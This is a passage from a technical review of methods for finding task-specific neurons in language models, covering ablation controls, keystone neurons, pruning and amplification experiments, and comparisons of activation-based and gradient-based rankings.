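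The drop in accuracy also depends on how far accuracy can fall. A model that answers 30% of four-option questions correctly is only 5 points above guessing. Unless it stops giving usable answers, its accuracy will barely change whichever neurons the experimenter switches off.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built such a matrix for 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using neurons chosen by gradients. The average loss was 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in different domains. Li and colleagues obtained a clear diagonal after excluding the neurons their tasks shared, much as in the legal study.

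### Some tasks break first

Real tasks differ greatly in how easily switching off neurons disrupts them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, zeroed growing numbers of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), MATH-500, MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and EvalPlus (Python programming). They count each row or column of a projection matrix as a neuron, in attention blocks as well as feed-forward blocks, so their percentages of neurons aren't directly comparable with those in other studies.

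| Random neurons zeroed | MMLU | MATH-500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 0.3% | 69.8% | 40.4% | 66.6% | 49.7% |
| 0.8% | 51.8% | 10.6% | 34.0% | 34.9% |
| 3% | 21.4% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model lost 79% of its accuracy on MATH-500 but only 27% on MMLU when 0.8% of its neurons were removed. If a search for mathematics neurons had selected them, this result would have looked like good evidence that they were specific to mathematics.

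The length of the answers may explain much of the difference. Suppose a damaged model makes an error it can't recover from on 1% of tokens. It would complete a 10-token answer without such an error about 90% of the time, but a 300-token solution only about 5% of the time. Comparing long mathematical solutions with short answers therefore biases the test towards finding that the neurons are specific to mathematics.

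A single random set is a weak control. When Ji and colleagues zeroed 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B, about 0.01% of the total, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94.2% to 63.8% while MMLU stayed at about 82%, possibly because the draw included an unusually important neuron. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of vision-language models, used a better control by averaging ten random sets for each comparison. Reporting the range across the sets would also show how much damage an unlucky draw can do.

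As with overlap, random sets should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. Otherwise, a difference in damage could be due to which layers the neurons are in, since a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

### Why removing very active neurons does more damage

Even a random set with the right number of neurons in each layer usually has lower activations than the selected set. This matters because a feed-forward block adds the sum of h_i d_i to the residual stream, where h_i is a neuron's activation and d_i is its output column. Zeroing a set of neurons removes their part of the sum. If their output columns point in roughly unrelated directions, the length of the change is

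√( Σ h_i² ‖d_i‖² )

Suppose the neurons' output columns are orthogonal and each has length 1. Zeroing 100 selected neurons with activations of 0.5 changes the residual stream by a vector of length 5, whereas zeroing 100 random neurons with activations of 0.1 changes it by a vector of length 1. Zeroing the selected set therefore changes the stream five times as much, regardless of what its neurons do. Adding one always-active neuron with an activation of 10 to the selected set raises the length from 5 to 11.2, and that neuron accounts for 80% of the squared change.

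Switching off a very active neuron also changes the size of every other feature, because normalisation rescales the residual vector to a standard length before each block. Suppose the vector has length 50, and is the sum of two perpendicular parts: the neuron's contribution, with length 30, and the rest, with length 40. The rest is normally 0.8 of the total length. Without the neuron it is the whole length, so after rescaling, the next block receives every other feature 25% larger than usual. Blocks trained on the usual proportions may then compute something quite different, even if the neuron carried no information about the task.

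A better control would pair each selected neuron with an unselected one in the same layer that has about the same mean absolute activation on the target task and, ideally, about the same h_i‖d_i‖. If ablating the selected neurons still does more damage, the size of the change can't explain the difference. This control is especially useful for the penalised score, because the two sets would be about equally active on arithmetic and would differ mainly in their activity on other tasks.

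Researchers rarely use such a control. The closest example is *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), which looked for neurons that respond to a concept in both audio and text. It compared ablating them with ablating five random sets of the same size and an equally large set of the neurons most responsive to audio. In ten of twelve cases, ablating a task's own concept neurons lowered accuracy on that task before an equally large ablation harmed any unrelated task. The researchers concluded from the comparison with audio neurons that recognition depends on the concept neurons rather than just on the most audio-specific ones. But they chose the audio neurons for being the most responsive and did not match them one by one to the concept neurons, so this control is looser than pairing.

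Mean ablation reduces the problem because it changes the residual stream by (h_i − m_i)d_i, where m_i is the neuron's average activation. For a neuron that stays within 0.5 of an average of 10, the change has a length of at most 0.5, compared with about 10 with zero ablation. The average is signed, so if a neuron's positive and negative activations cancel out, mean ablation is the same as zero ablation.

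The choice of text used to compute the average also matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 2.0 on arithmetic and 0 on everything else. Replacing the activation with its average over arithmetic problems changes nothing on arithmetic, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the neuron. Averaging over the comparison tasks, or over a mixture of tasks, avoids this.

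Han and colleagues obtained similar results with zero and mean ablation. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to compensate for deleted attention neurons by adding their average contribution back as a fixed bias, but early tests went poorly. In Pochinkov's later experiments on attention neurons, mean ablation did slightly less harm than zero ablation.

### Neurons that every task seems to need

Removing very active neurons does the most damage when they are what Ji and colleagues call keystone neurons. These are highly active on every task, and the model breaks without them. To find them, Ji and colleagues gave each model four prompts, one from each of the benchmarks above, and averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the generated answer. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their block on all four prompts, then zeroed a growing share of these until the model's performance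 collapsed.

The procedure searches for a set of neurons that causes collapse when zeroed, so only the set's small size is surprising. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 neurons (0.0072% of the total) reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, while zeroing 90 random neurons lowered it by at most 2.2 points. The same thing happened in every model tested, from 0.5 to 47 billion parameters, although some of the sets contained thousands of neurons. The sets were also stable across prompts. Five non-overlapping groups of prompts produced sets with average Jaccard overlaps between 74% and 97%, depending on the model.

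Several controls rule out simple explanations. Zeroing the same number of neurons with unusually large weights did less damage than zeroing the selected ones. It lowered MMLU from 71.3% to 67.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 75.7% to 45.2% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing random neurons from each type of projection matrix had little effect. But the controls don't include neurons that are as active as the selected ones on only one or two of the prompts, so the results can't separate the effect of high activation from the effect of being active on every task.

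Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their average over an answer also reduced every score to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is surprising, because these neurons vary little relative to their average. The scores may have fallen because a small relative change in a very large activation is still large in absolute terms. If a neuron's activation is usually 100 and varies by 5%, a constant is typically wrong by 5, which may be more than most neurons' entire activation. Mean ablation can therefore still cause general damage.

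A score of zero on MMLU is also worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The model must have stopped producing answers in a usable form, so the score doesn't measure how much it still knows. Researchers often check whether an ablated model still handles ordinary language by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens. Removing the keystone neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, from 11.8 to 522, so the model had lost its general ability to predict text.

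In Qwen3-8B, however, perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, even though accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks. The same intervention on random neurons raised perplexity to 17.2. The model could still predict existing text fairly well, so Ji and colleagues' conclusion that it had lost all its capabilities is doubtful. But perplexity may not reveal a failure to write, because it is measured by giving the model the correct preceding words. When the model generates an answer, it has to continue from its own mistakes. A fluency check should therefore include generated text and count how many answers repeat endlessly or never finish.

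Keystone neurons are a reason to test a set selected by the activation method on every task before interpreting a drop in performance on one. The penalty doesn't reliably exclude always-active neurons, so a set of thousands might contain a few dozen, and these could cause most of the damage when the set is switched off.

### Pruning mathematics and code models

Siam and colleagues ran the fullest test of neurons chosen by comparing activation between tasks. They used Qwen2.5 models that specialise in mathematics or code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They scored the neurons on 800 prompts from each dataset, with reading comprehension and everyday conversation as the comparison tasks. They then deleted the same share of feed-forward neurons from every layer. Deleting a neuron has the same effect as zero ablation. The exact shares differ slightly from the rounded figures below because they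 kept the number of remaining neurons divisible by 128 for faster computation.

In their main experiment, they deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. This tests whether a mathematics model can do without neurons that are relatively inactive on mathematics. They measured accuracy on GSM8K for the mathematics models and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the code models.

| Lowest-scoring neurons deleted | 7B mathematics | 1.5B mathematics | 7B code | 1.5B code |
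|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.47% | 84.0% | 85.37% | 62.80% |
| 10% | 92.19% | 82.11% | 79.27% | 45.12% |
| 20% | 85.67% | 68.92% | 65.85% | 32.93% |
| 30% | 68.69% | 47.38% | 51.22% | 19.51% |
| 35% | 57.85% | 22.37% | 43.29% | 6.71% |

The 7B mathematics model lost less than 9 points when a fifth of its feed-forward neurons were removed, while the small code model lost 15 points after only 5% were removed. Deleting random neurons instead did more harm in every model at every level, with both random seeds. The scores therefore give some information about which neurons a task can do without, though two seeds give only a rough idea of how much the results vary between random sets.

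Accuracy alone understates the damage, because the researchers counted an answer as correct even if the model began to repeat itself afterwards. They let the models write up to 1,024 tokens and counted "traps", in which a model repeats symbols or phrases, or fails to stop. Traps occurred in 0.45% of the 7B mathematics model's original answers, 27.5% after deleting 20% of neurons and 99.55% after deleting 35%. In many of these cases, the model had already reached the correct answer, so at 35% it still solved more than half of the problems but almost never ended its answer properly. Deleting 35% of neurons in the 7B code model caused traps in only 13% of answers.

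Fine-tuning the 7B mathematics model with 35% of its neurons missing repaired much of the damage, raising accuracy from 57.85% to 73.84% and lowering the trap rate to 18.12%. The remaining neurons could perform some of the missing neurons' functions or adjust to their absence.

The evidence for task-specific neurons comes mainly from a second experiment, in which Siam and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring neurons instead. Performance on the target task was close to failure when about 5% were deleted and collapsed completely near 10%, and many answers became incoherent or repetitive. Deleting the lowest-scoring 10% had lowered the 7B mathematics model's performance by only 2.3 points. They conclude that a small part of the network holds most of the information critical to the task. But 10% of the 7B model is about 54,000 neurons, and in the legal study suppressing just 0.5% was enough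 to make some models fail.

The comparison tasks test whether these neurons are specific to mathematics or code. Siam and colleagues report that deleting the highest-scoring 10% reduced performance on the target task nearly to zero, while performance on the comparison tasks stayed relatively stable. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons harmed the comparison tasks most. The models did not fail at every task, which counts against the idea that the failure came from a few neurons in the set that the whole model depends on.

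On the comparison tasks, the researchers measured how similar a pruned model's output was to the original model's output, not whether it was correct. They used 200 prompts for each task, with one automatic similarity score for reading comprehension and another for conversation, and plotted the average of the two scores without giving the values. An answer that changes a date from 1912 to 1921 may be very similar to the original and still be wrong. The comparison tasks also allow shorter answers than multi-step mathematics does, so general damage to the model could ruin a long solution but leave these shorter answers mostly intact.

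The size of the activations could also produce this pattern of losses, even if the model made no special use of the highest- or lowest-scoring neurons. Deleting neurons removes more from the residual stream on the task where they are more active, which is mathematics for the highest-scoring neurons and conversation for the lowest-scoring ones. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the link between score and activity, because a quiet neuron can also score highly, but doesn't remove it. Deleting a third set of neurons that are as active on mathematics as the highest-scoring ones would help to distinguish the two explanations.

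### Deleting the ability to write code

Pochinkov and Schoots, whom Siam and colleagues cite, introduced the idea of pruning a language model by relative activation. In their main experiments, they tried to make a model forget code and retain general text, or the reverse. They ranked feed-forward neurons by the forget-to-retain ratio described earlier, deleted the top 2%, and repeated this until none remained. They recalculated the scores at each of the 50 steps because one part of a model may take over the function of another that has been removed.

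In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% of its original value when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When the drop on code reached about 80%, the drop on general text was 20%. The contrast was larger in perplexity, which doubled on general text and rose 64-fold on code. The method is therefore selective, but removing most of the model's ability to predict code also considerably worsened its predictions of general text.

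Accuracy here means how often the model predicts the next token correctly, not whether the code it writes works. Much of a program consists of spaces, line breaks and punctuation, so a model could lose accuracy by getting worse at predicting layout. Pochinkov and Schoots also measured accuracy without the 50 most common tokens and found slightly greater selectivity, which suggests that layout doesn't explain the whole effect.

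Pochinkov and Schoots summarised selectivity as the largest gap, over 50 steps, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. For feed-forward neurons, the gap was 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B, 52.4 in Galactica-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. For attention neurons, it was 28.4, 41.7 and 46.6, in the same order. Pythia was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes feed-forward neurons more specialised. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the three models also differ in their training data and other design choices. The largest of 50 gaps also shows each method at its best, and someone using the method would have to decide where to stop.

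Their work on toxic text shows why a fluency check matters. They deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B. The share of outputs above the toxicity threshold fell from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU accuracy barely changed (33.6% to 33.0%). When they deleted more neurons, MMLU accuracy fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. The share of toxic outputs was still zero because the model now produced garbled text, so the toxicity measure alone would not have revealed the damage.

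Pochinkov and Schoots saw this collapse only when they deleted feed-forward neurons. They suspect that they had removed some very active neurons, which disrupted normalisation. They didn't test this, but it would fit the calculation above. The collapse also shows that a ratio score doesn't reliably protect the neurons a model needs for every task.

### Turning neurons up

Amplification asks whether a task improves when its neurons contribute more. In a trained model, there is a general reason not to expect much. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor r has the same effect as multiplying its output column d by r. If L is the model's average loss on its training data, the effect of a small amplification is

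dL/dr = d · (∂L/∂d)

with the derivative taken at r = 1. Once training has found a minimum, ∂L/∂d is zero, so a small amplification doesn't change the average loss. Any small gain on one kind of text must come with losses on others. The losses can be hard to notice if the task is rare. If arithmetic made up 1% of the training data and its loss fell by 0.5, a rise of only 0.005 on all other text would cancel the gain. Real training never reaches an exact minimum, and a model may face new kinds of data later, so there can still be some room for improvement.

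Akhtar and colleagues tested amplification in GPT-2 Medium on 12 tasks, which were easy, medium and hard versions of mathematics, poetry, code completion and logic. They selected neurons by comparison with neutral text, then tried 24 layers, 7 neuron counts (from 3 to 25) and 12 multipliers (from 1.1 to 2.4), which gives 2,016 configurations per task and 24,192 in all. They describe the intervention as scaling the output of the feed-forward block, so it may have acted on entries of that output rather than on neurons in the hidden layer.

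The strongest predictor of improvement was the probability the model gave to the correct token before amplification. For the five tasks where this was below 0.07, the probability rose by an average of 27.85% of its starting value, and by up to 70.3%. The other seven tasks started above 0.10 and rarely gained more than 7%. Across the 12 tasks, the rank correlation between starting probability and improvement was −0.762 (p = 0.004). The ordinary correlation was −0.503, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Akhtar and colleagues infer that the relevant neurons are underactive when the model lacks confidence and already fully active when it is confident.

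This result arises largely because gains are measured as a percentage of the starting value. The mathematics tasks had starting probabilities between 0.003 and 0.026. A gain of 27.85% would raise the highest of these to 0.033, so another token would still almost always be more likely. The coding tasks started between 0.32 and 0.51 and gained 3.2% on average. That is 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points or less for a typical gain in mathematics, so coding gained more in absolute terms. In preliminary results for Pythia-160M, arithmetic also had a large percentage gain, 179% on average, from starting probabilities of no more than 0.0032.

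The correlation is also based on only 12 points, even though there are 2,016 configurations for each task, because all of a task's configurations have the same starting probability. Every mathematics task started with a low probability and every code and logic task with a high one, so it is hard to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of subject. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their core experiments cover only two small GPT-2 models and that the thresholds probably won't transfer to other models. They don't report a control with randomly chosen neurons, so scaling any 15 neurons in the same layer might have had a similar effect.

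Multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 reduced poetry fluency by 8 to 12 percentage points, while amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic. According to the paper, this is because a change in layer 8 affects every later layer, whereas the arithmetic is already complete by layer 21. But later layers still have to turn the arithmetic result into a token, so a change in layer 21 could have affected the answer. Another section of the paper also contradicts the poetry result, reporting that amplifying the layer 8 neurons had almost no effect on poetry. Without a comparison to randomly chosen neurons, even a drop of 8 to 12 points wouldn't show that arithmetic and poetry compete for the same neurons.

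A further experiment used 200 film-review sentences from SST-2. Neurons selected by comparison with neutral text were of little use, because 53% of those selected for positive sentiment were also selected for negative sentiment. Akhtar and colleagues therefore compared positive and negative examples directly and selected ten neurons for each. Amplifying neurons in layer 21 with multipliers around 12 raised accuracy by up to 59.1 points, from 34.8%, on the 66 sentences where the model was least certain. Accuracy didn't change on the sentences where the model was most certain.

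Accuracy rose by 59.1 points, to 93.9%. Reversing every answer would have produced only 65.2%, so the intervention must have pushed different sentences in different directions. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether to amplify the positive or the negative neurons for a given sentence. If they used the correct label, the intervention gave the model the answer. Otherwise, this would be by far the most impressive amplification result discussed here, since Song and colleagues gained at most 5.1 points on any task, and it would be well worth repeating on new sentences.

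### Overwriting language neurons

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* tested whether changing a language's neurons could improve a model's performance in that language. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral Nemo (12B) on English examples of a task, then tested the models in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The researchers selected neurons for each language either by entropy (LAPE) or by how often a neuron's activation exceeded a percentile threshold.

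The experiment replaced each selected neuron's activation with one of four constants: zero, or the neuron's mean, 10th percentile or 90th percentile activation on Wikipedia text in the target language. Setting a neuron to its 90th percentile usually turns it up, but unlike multiplication, it gives the neuron the same activation on every token. This removes any information in the neuron's variation, so the experiment can't rule out that multiplying the activations would help.

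On XNLI, the largest gain was for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo, where accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.1%. Most changes slightly reduced accuracy. The worst, using the 10th percentile in the same model and language, reduced it to 40.7%. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to polysemantic neurons, because overwriting a neuron that responds to a language may also erase information needed for the task.

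The XQuAD results vary much more. In Llama 3.1, setting the Chinese neurons to their mean raised the share of exactly correct answers (exact match) from 56% to 61% for neurons selected by percentile, but lowered it to 10% for neurons selected by entropy. The two methods selected largely different neurons. The exact-match scores are all whole numbers, which may mean that each test had only about 100 questions. If so, the 5-point gain could easily be chance, but the 46-point drop is too large to explain that way.

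The model's F1 score, which gives credit for partial overlap with the correct answer, fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers must still have contained much of the right text. The intervention may have changed how the model phrased its answers or where it ended them, and an exact-match score counts such answers as wrong. The loss in exact match therefore doesn't mean that the model had stopped understanding Chinese.

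The researchers also argue that zero is a poor way to deactivate a neuron, because zeroing the language neurons increased perplexity but did little harm to task performance. On XNLI, zeroing never lowered scores by more than 1.6 points. On XQuAD, it did little harm for most of the sets selected by percentile, but not for those selected by entropy. Zeroing the entropy-selected neurons reduced exact matches from 39% to 13% for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo, and from 56% to 33% for Chinese in Llama 3.1. Whether these neurons appear necessary depends on both the selection method and the task used to test them.

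Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the language neurons instead of overwriting them. Accuracy on XNLI hardly changed, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. They also trained the attention layers in all of these runs, which may have been enough to learn the task without any contribution from the selected neurons.

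## Whether high activation means importance

Ranking neurons by activation assumes that a neuron with a larger activation does more for the task. The penalised score also assumes that a neuron whose activation rises more on one task does more for that task in particular. A little calculus shows when these assumptions hold. Several recent studies have also compared rankings by activation with rankings by estimated effect on the output.

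### The effect of switching off one neuron

Let a be a neuron's activation on one token, and let L(a) be the model's loss as a function of that activation. A straight-line approximation gives

L(0) ≈ L(a) − a · ∂L/∂a

so zeroing the neuron changes the loss by about −a · ∂L/∂a. A positive value means that the model does worse without the neuron. Leng and Xiong's relevance score is the absolute value of this first-order estimate.

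For example, a neuron with activation 4 and gradient −0.01 has an estimate of 0.04, while one with activation 0.5 and gradient −0.4 has an estimate of 0.20. Ranking neurons by activation size is therefore correct only if their gradients are similar, or at least vary less than their activations.

There is no general reason to expect similar gradients. A neuron affects the rest of the model only through the vector a·d that it adds to the residual stream. If r is the residual stream just after the block, the chain rule gives

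∂L/∂a = d · ∂L/∂r = ‖d‖ × ‖∂L/∂r‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the neuron's output column and the direction in which the loss rises fastest. On a given token, ‖∂L/∂r‖ is the same for every neuron in a layer, so their gradients differ only through ‖d‖ and cos θ. In Llama-2-7b these vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. A neuron with a cosine of 0.16 would have ten times the effect per unit of activation, and one whose column is perpendicular to the gradient would have no first-order effect, however active it was.

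The gradient can also differ between tasks when the activation is the same. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on both arithmetic and code, its penalised score with λ = 1 is zero. But if its gradient has a size of 0.3 on arithmetic and 0.01 on code, the model relies on it mainly for arithmetic, and the penalty removes a neuron the search is meant to find.

*From Heads to Neurons* gives three reasons why ranking by activation size may select many irrelevant neurons. A very active neuron may be polysemantic, it may work against the correct answer, or later attention heads may filter out its output. The sign of the first-order estimate can identify neurons that work against the correct answer. For example, a neuron with activation 4 and gradient +0.05 has an estimate of −0.20, so the model would do better without it. Leng and Xiong's score discards the sign by taking the absolute value.

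### Rescaling a neuron

A gated neuron's activation has no fixed scale. Multiplying its row u of W_up by a positive number c and dividing its column d of W_down by c leaves the model's output unchanged, but makes the neuron's mean absolute activation and penalised score c times as large. A large enough c would therefore move any neuron with a positive score to the top of the ranking. The first-order estimate stays the same under this rescaling, because the activation is multiplied by c and the gradient with respect to it is divided by c.

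Some of the variants from earlier sections also escape the problem:

| Score | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | c |
| Penalised score, any λ | c |
| Ratio of activity on target and comparison tasks | 1 |
| Difference divided by a standard deviation | 1 |
| Firing frequency, and entropy based on it | 1 |
| Mean absolute activation × ‖d‖ | 1 |
| SEAP's s_F (variance × squared length of d) | 1 |
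| SEAP's s_W (squared length of activations × sum of absolute weights in d) | c |
| Activation × gradient | 1 |

The ratio and the standardised difference stay exactly the same only if the denominator omits the small constant ε. SEAP's s_W changes even though it includes the weights, because it squares the activations but not the weights, which leaves a factor of c²/c = c.

Training often limits this freedom. Many training recipes use weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and so favours the scale c that minimises c²‖u‖² + ‖d‖² / c². At this minimum, the rescaled row and column have equal lengths. Even then, the length of d can vary from neuron to neuron. If two neurons are equally active but one has ‖d‖ = 0.5 and the other ‖d‖ = 2, the second writes a vector four times as long. Multiplying each neuron's score by ‖d‖ corrects for this with little extra computation, because the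 lengths come directly from the weights.

The argument doesn't apply exactly to every model. GPT-2's neurons, for instance, have no gate, and each applies a curved function to its only input, so multiplying that input by c doesn't multiply the activation by c.

### Seven rankings under ablation

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking units in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each ranking, they zeroed the lowest-ranked units and, in a separate test, the highest-ranked ones. If the ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked units should do little damage and zeroing the highest-ranked ones should do a lot. They measured the damage by perplexity on WikiText-2.

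One ranking used mean absolute activation over 128 short passages. Two others, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), worked backwards from the model's output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over 16 steps from a zero baseline, and LRP divides credit for the output among the units of each layer in turn. The remaining four used weight size, the weights combined with the size of their inputs, random numbers, and the average of the integrated-gradients and LRP ranks.

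Zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of units in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity from 10.6 to 98 when units were ranked by integrated gradients, 830 when ranked by LRP, and about 140,000 when ranked by mean activation. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 140,000 is slightly worse than guessing every token at random. Even with the integrated-gradients ranking, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 67.1% to 38.3%.

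Zeroing 5% is a more informative test because fewer of the models have collapsed. The table gives perplexities, with two figures for random units because Eswar and colleagues zeroed both the lowest and the highest 5% by random score.

| Model | Unedited | Random 5% | Least active 5% | Lowest 5% by integrated gradients | Most active 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 993 and 15,100 | 430 | 24.8 | 298,000 |
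| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 419 and 882 | 495 | 17.2 | 164,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 5,647 and 101 | 4,175 | 13.3 | 715,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 35.0 and 90.8 | 304 | 22.3 | 57,600 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 34.5 and 44.2 | 19.0 | 45.1 | 13.4 million |

Low activation was a poor sign that a unit was dispensable. In the Llama models, zeroing the least active 5% of units did damage on the same scale as zeroing random units, and in Qwen3-8B it did more damage. The two results for zeroing random units in Llama-3.1-8B differ by a factor of 56, so small differences here mean little. The least active units must include some that are important to the model's performance, and a search for highly active neurons would miss them.

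Gemma is an exception. Zeroing its least active 10% had no measurable effect, while zeroing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients tripled perplexity. One possible reason is that the ranking includes layers from Gemma 3 12B's image encoder that are idle on text. The study counts 499 layers in this model, which isn't a multiple of the seven projections in each transformer block, so the count may include more than those projections.

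Activation looks much better at the top of the ranking. In every model, zeroing the most active 5% was at least 19 times as harmful as the worse of the two random figures. In the Llama models, it was about as harmful as zeroing the top 5% by integrated gradients, but all of these models had collapsed by that point, so the comparison can't show which ranking is better. Removing very active units also changes the model more, whatever they do for a task (see the discussion of ablation controls).

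Each of these units is an output of a projection matrix, in attention or feed-forward blocks, so it is not quite a neuron in the sense used in this report. In Llama-3.1-8B, two-thirds of the units are outputs of W_gate or W_up, and zeroing one of these switches off one neuron. But Eswar and colleagues rank each output by its own size, not by the product h. A gate output of −8 counts as highly active, although its value after SiLU is −0.003 and the neuron is practically off. They also rank the outputs of all the matrices together, so if one matrix tends to produce smaller numbers than the others, its outputs rank near the bottom, whatever their importance. Ranking neurons by h alone might therefore work better than mean activation did here.

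The audit also compared rankings based on different amounts of data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean-activation ranking from 8 passages had a rank correlation of 0.994 with the one from 128 passages, higher than for integrated gradients (0.965) or LRP (0.913). The 128 passages included the original 8, which raises all three figures. Mean activation was the most repeatable of the three methods but the worst at finding dispensable units. A ranking with high split-half overlap is therefore reliable, but it may not measure importance. In the same model, rankings based on activation or weight size were negatively correlated with those based on attribution (rank correlations between −0.30 and −0.58), perhaps partly because different matrices were combined in one list.

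A second experiment tried to make instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests by zeroing units that promote compliance. The attribution scores compared harmful with harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing units selected by attribution raised the refusal rate on hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%. Zeroing units selected by activation size lowered the rate on hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. This is weaker evidence against the penalised score than it seems, because the activation ranking didn't subtract activity on harmless prompts, as a fair comparison would require.

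### Language neurons by two measures

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) made such a comparison for languages in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They looked for Chinese and English neurons using translated pairs of sentences, with 32 sentences per language to select neurons and 12 to test them. After zeroing one language's neurons, they measured how much more the loss rose on that language than on the other.

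They first ranked the neurons by the average of |a · ∂L/∂a|, the size of the first-order estimate. The Chinese neurons were significantly selective in all 17 models, and the English neurons in only five. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the two languages, using the highest activation in each sentence. This is close to the penalised score with λ = 1 and one comparison task. With this ranking, the Chinese neurons were significantly selective in seven of the nine models, and so were the English neurons.

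The gradient-based score was not clearly better than the activation score. It was more reliable for Chinese, but the activation score found selective English neurons more often. Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between being active for a language and having a large effect on the loss. However, one score also averages over tokens while the other takes a maximum, and the test used only 12 sentences per language.

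Part of the asymmetry under the gradient-based score could arise because Chinese is easier to disrupt. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 9.8 more on Chinese than on English, while zeroing the English neurons raised it by 0.7 less on English than on Chinese. If any damaging ablation added an extra 5.25 to the loss on Chinese, then without that extra, zeroing either set would raise the loss by 4.55 more on its own language than on the other. Adding the two measured differences (9.8 and −0.7) cancels any such extra loss, and when Wu and colleagues did this, the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. This doesn't explain why the activation score did better for English, but it suggests that both sets are more specific than separate tests for each language imply.

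The same audit found that the neuron most selective for a concept, such as Paris or a dolphin, can be a poor means of making the model write about that concept. Fixing the neuron's activation at a chosen value made the text worse without introducing the concept, whereas adding a direction that spans many entries of the residual stream did introduce it.

### Baselines for concepts and images

Two other studies compare their own rankings with earlier ones. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for neurons associated with concepts such as hate speech in GPT-2 large, which has 184,320 feed-forward neurons. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful sentences, fed the result back in as an input, and zeroed each neuron in turn. They scored each neuron by the total change in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words. Because the sentences are averaged first,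 the method needs only one test per neuron, rather than one per neuron for each sentence.

Kavuri and colleagues compared rankings by switching off each method's top ten neurons and measuring how well the model predicted the last token of ten hateful sentences. They report that their method did better than most of the others. With only ten sentences, one or two unusual cases could change the order of the methods. The score also passes each block's output directly to the final prediction step, so it can't detect a neuron that acts through later layers. Kavuri and colleagues note that researchers doubt whether quick measures such as a neuron's activation reflect what the model uses, and that there is no standard way to check.

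*From Heads to Neurons* estimates how much a neuron directly favours the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the dot product of its output column with a vector for that answer. It then disturbs the attention heads that matter for the task and scores the neuron by how far this estimate falls. The method needs no gradients, and rescaling a neuron doesn't change its score. The study tested two vision-language models on answering questions about images, reading text in images, captioning, and matching images to text, with separate images for selecting and testing neurons. It reports that masking the neurons it selected lowered performance more than masking those chosen by existing methods, on all four tasks in both models.

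It also found that important neurons shared by several tasks were more influential than those specific to one. A penalty for activity on other tasks would rank many of these shared neurons lower. The penalty makes sense for finding what distinguishes a task, but the resulting set may leave out much of what the task depends on.

### What gradient-based selection finds

The 46-task study by Han and colleagues gives the strongest evidence that attribution can identify neurons specific to a type of task. It covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is

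(activation on the alternative − activation on the original) × gradient

where the gradient measures how the neuron affects the model's preference for one answer over the other. This estimates the effect of replacing the original activation with the alternative one, not with zero. It also deals with always-active neurons without a separate penalty, because a neuron with an activation of 10 on both problems scores zero.

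Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by 0.1% at most, so even tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than chance would produce. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, it largely recovered the four domains.

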